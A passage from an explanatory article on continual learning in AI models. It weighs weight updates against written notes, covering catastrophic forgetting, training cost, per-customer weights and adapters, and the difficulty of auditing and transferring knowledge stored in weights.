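Lampinen concedes, however, that AI may be able to reach a given goal without learning on the job. A model might learn a new branch of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician and still discover something new in it, as models have recently done. The same could be true of an office job. An employer who gets good accounts on time has no reason to care whether preparing last year's accounts made this year's easier for the model. The employer would care if the job kept changing and the model needed as much help with the tenth change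 as with the first.

### What weight updates cost

Even if training can teach things that notes can't, a company may have good reasons not to train a model constantly. The oldest is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. When training adjusts them for a new task, nothing preserves the values that an old task depended on unless examples of the old task are mixed in or something else limits how much the weights change.

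Lampinen thinks this problem has become much less serious, though he doesn't claim it is solved. Larger networks forget less, partly because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less. Networks with broad earlier training also forget less than those that start from scratch. Companies already train their models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Some apparent forgetting is shallow, since retraining only the last layers can bring an old ability back. If he is right, experiments on small models such as Qwen3-8B probably exaggerate how much a leading model would forget.

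Training is also slow and needs a lot of examples. In the study by Harrington and colleagues, each stage trained a small model on 500 examples and took up to an hour on eight high-end chips. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, even a month of one worker's records is very little to train on. A note takes a few seconds to write and can work after a single mistake. If someone tells an agent on Monday that a client has moved office, the agent needs to know it on Tuesday, so a model that learned through its weights would probably still need notes for such things.

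Keeping separate weights for each customer would be the most awkward cost, because companies would lose the savings from sharing one set. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* cites a rough estimate that a model like DeepSeek-V3 has to produce more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time to use its chips fully. A large company with thousands of busy agents could reach that number, but one person could not. Adapters might solve much of this, because customers could share the main weights and each have a small set of extra numbers. The weight updates that helped in the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues used adapters, but nobody has shown that an adapter can hold what an editor learns in six months.

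Weights that keep changing are also harder to check. Companies and regulators mostly test a model before its release, and Patel points out that such a test would mean much less if the weights changed every day. He suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. A user can open a memory file, find a false entry and delete it, but nobody can do that reliably with a set of weights.

Notes are also easier to move than weight updates. When a company releases a better model, the new model can read the old one's notes, but it might have to relearn a customer's job if that knowledge was in the old model's weights. The customer can also take the notes to a competitor. Patel expects AI companies to profit from knowledge that is stored in weights, because a customer who left would in effect be replacing an employee who had months of experience with one who had to be trained from scratch.
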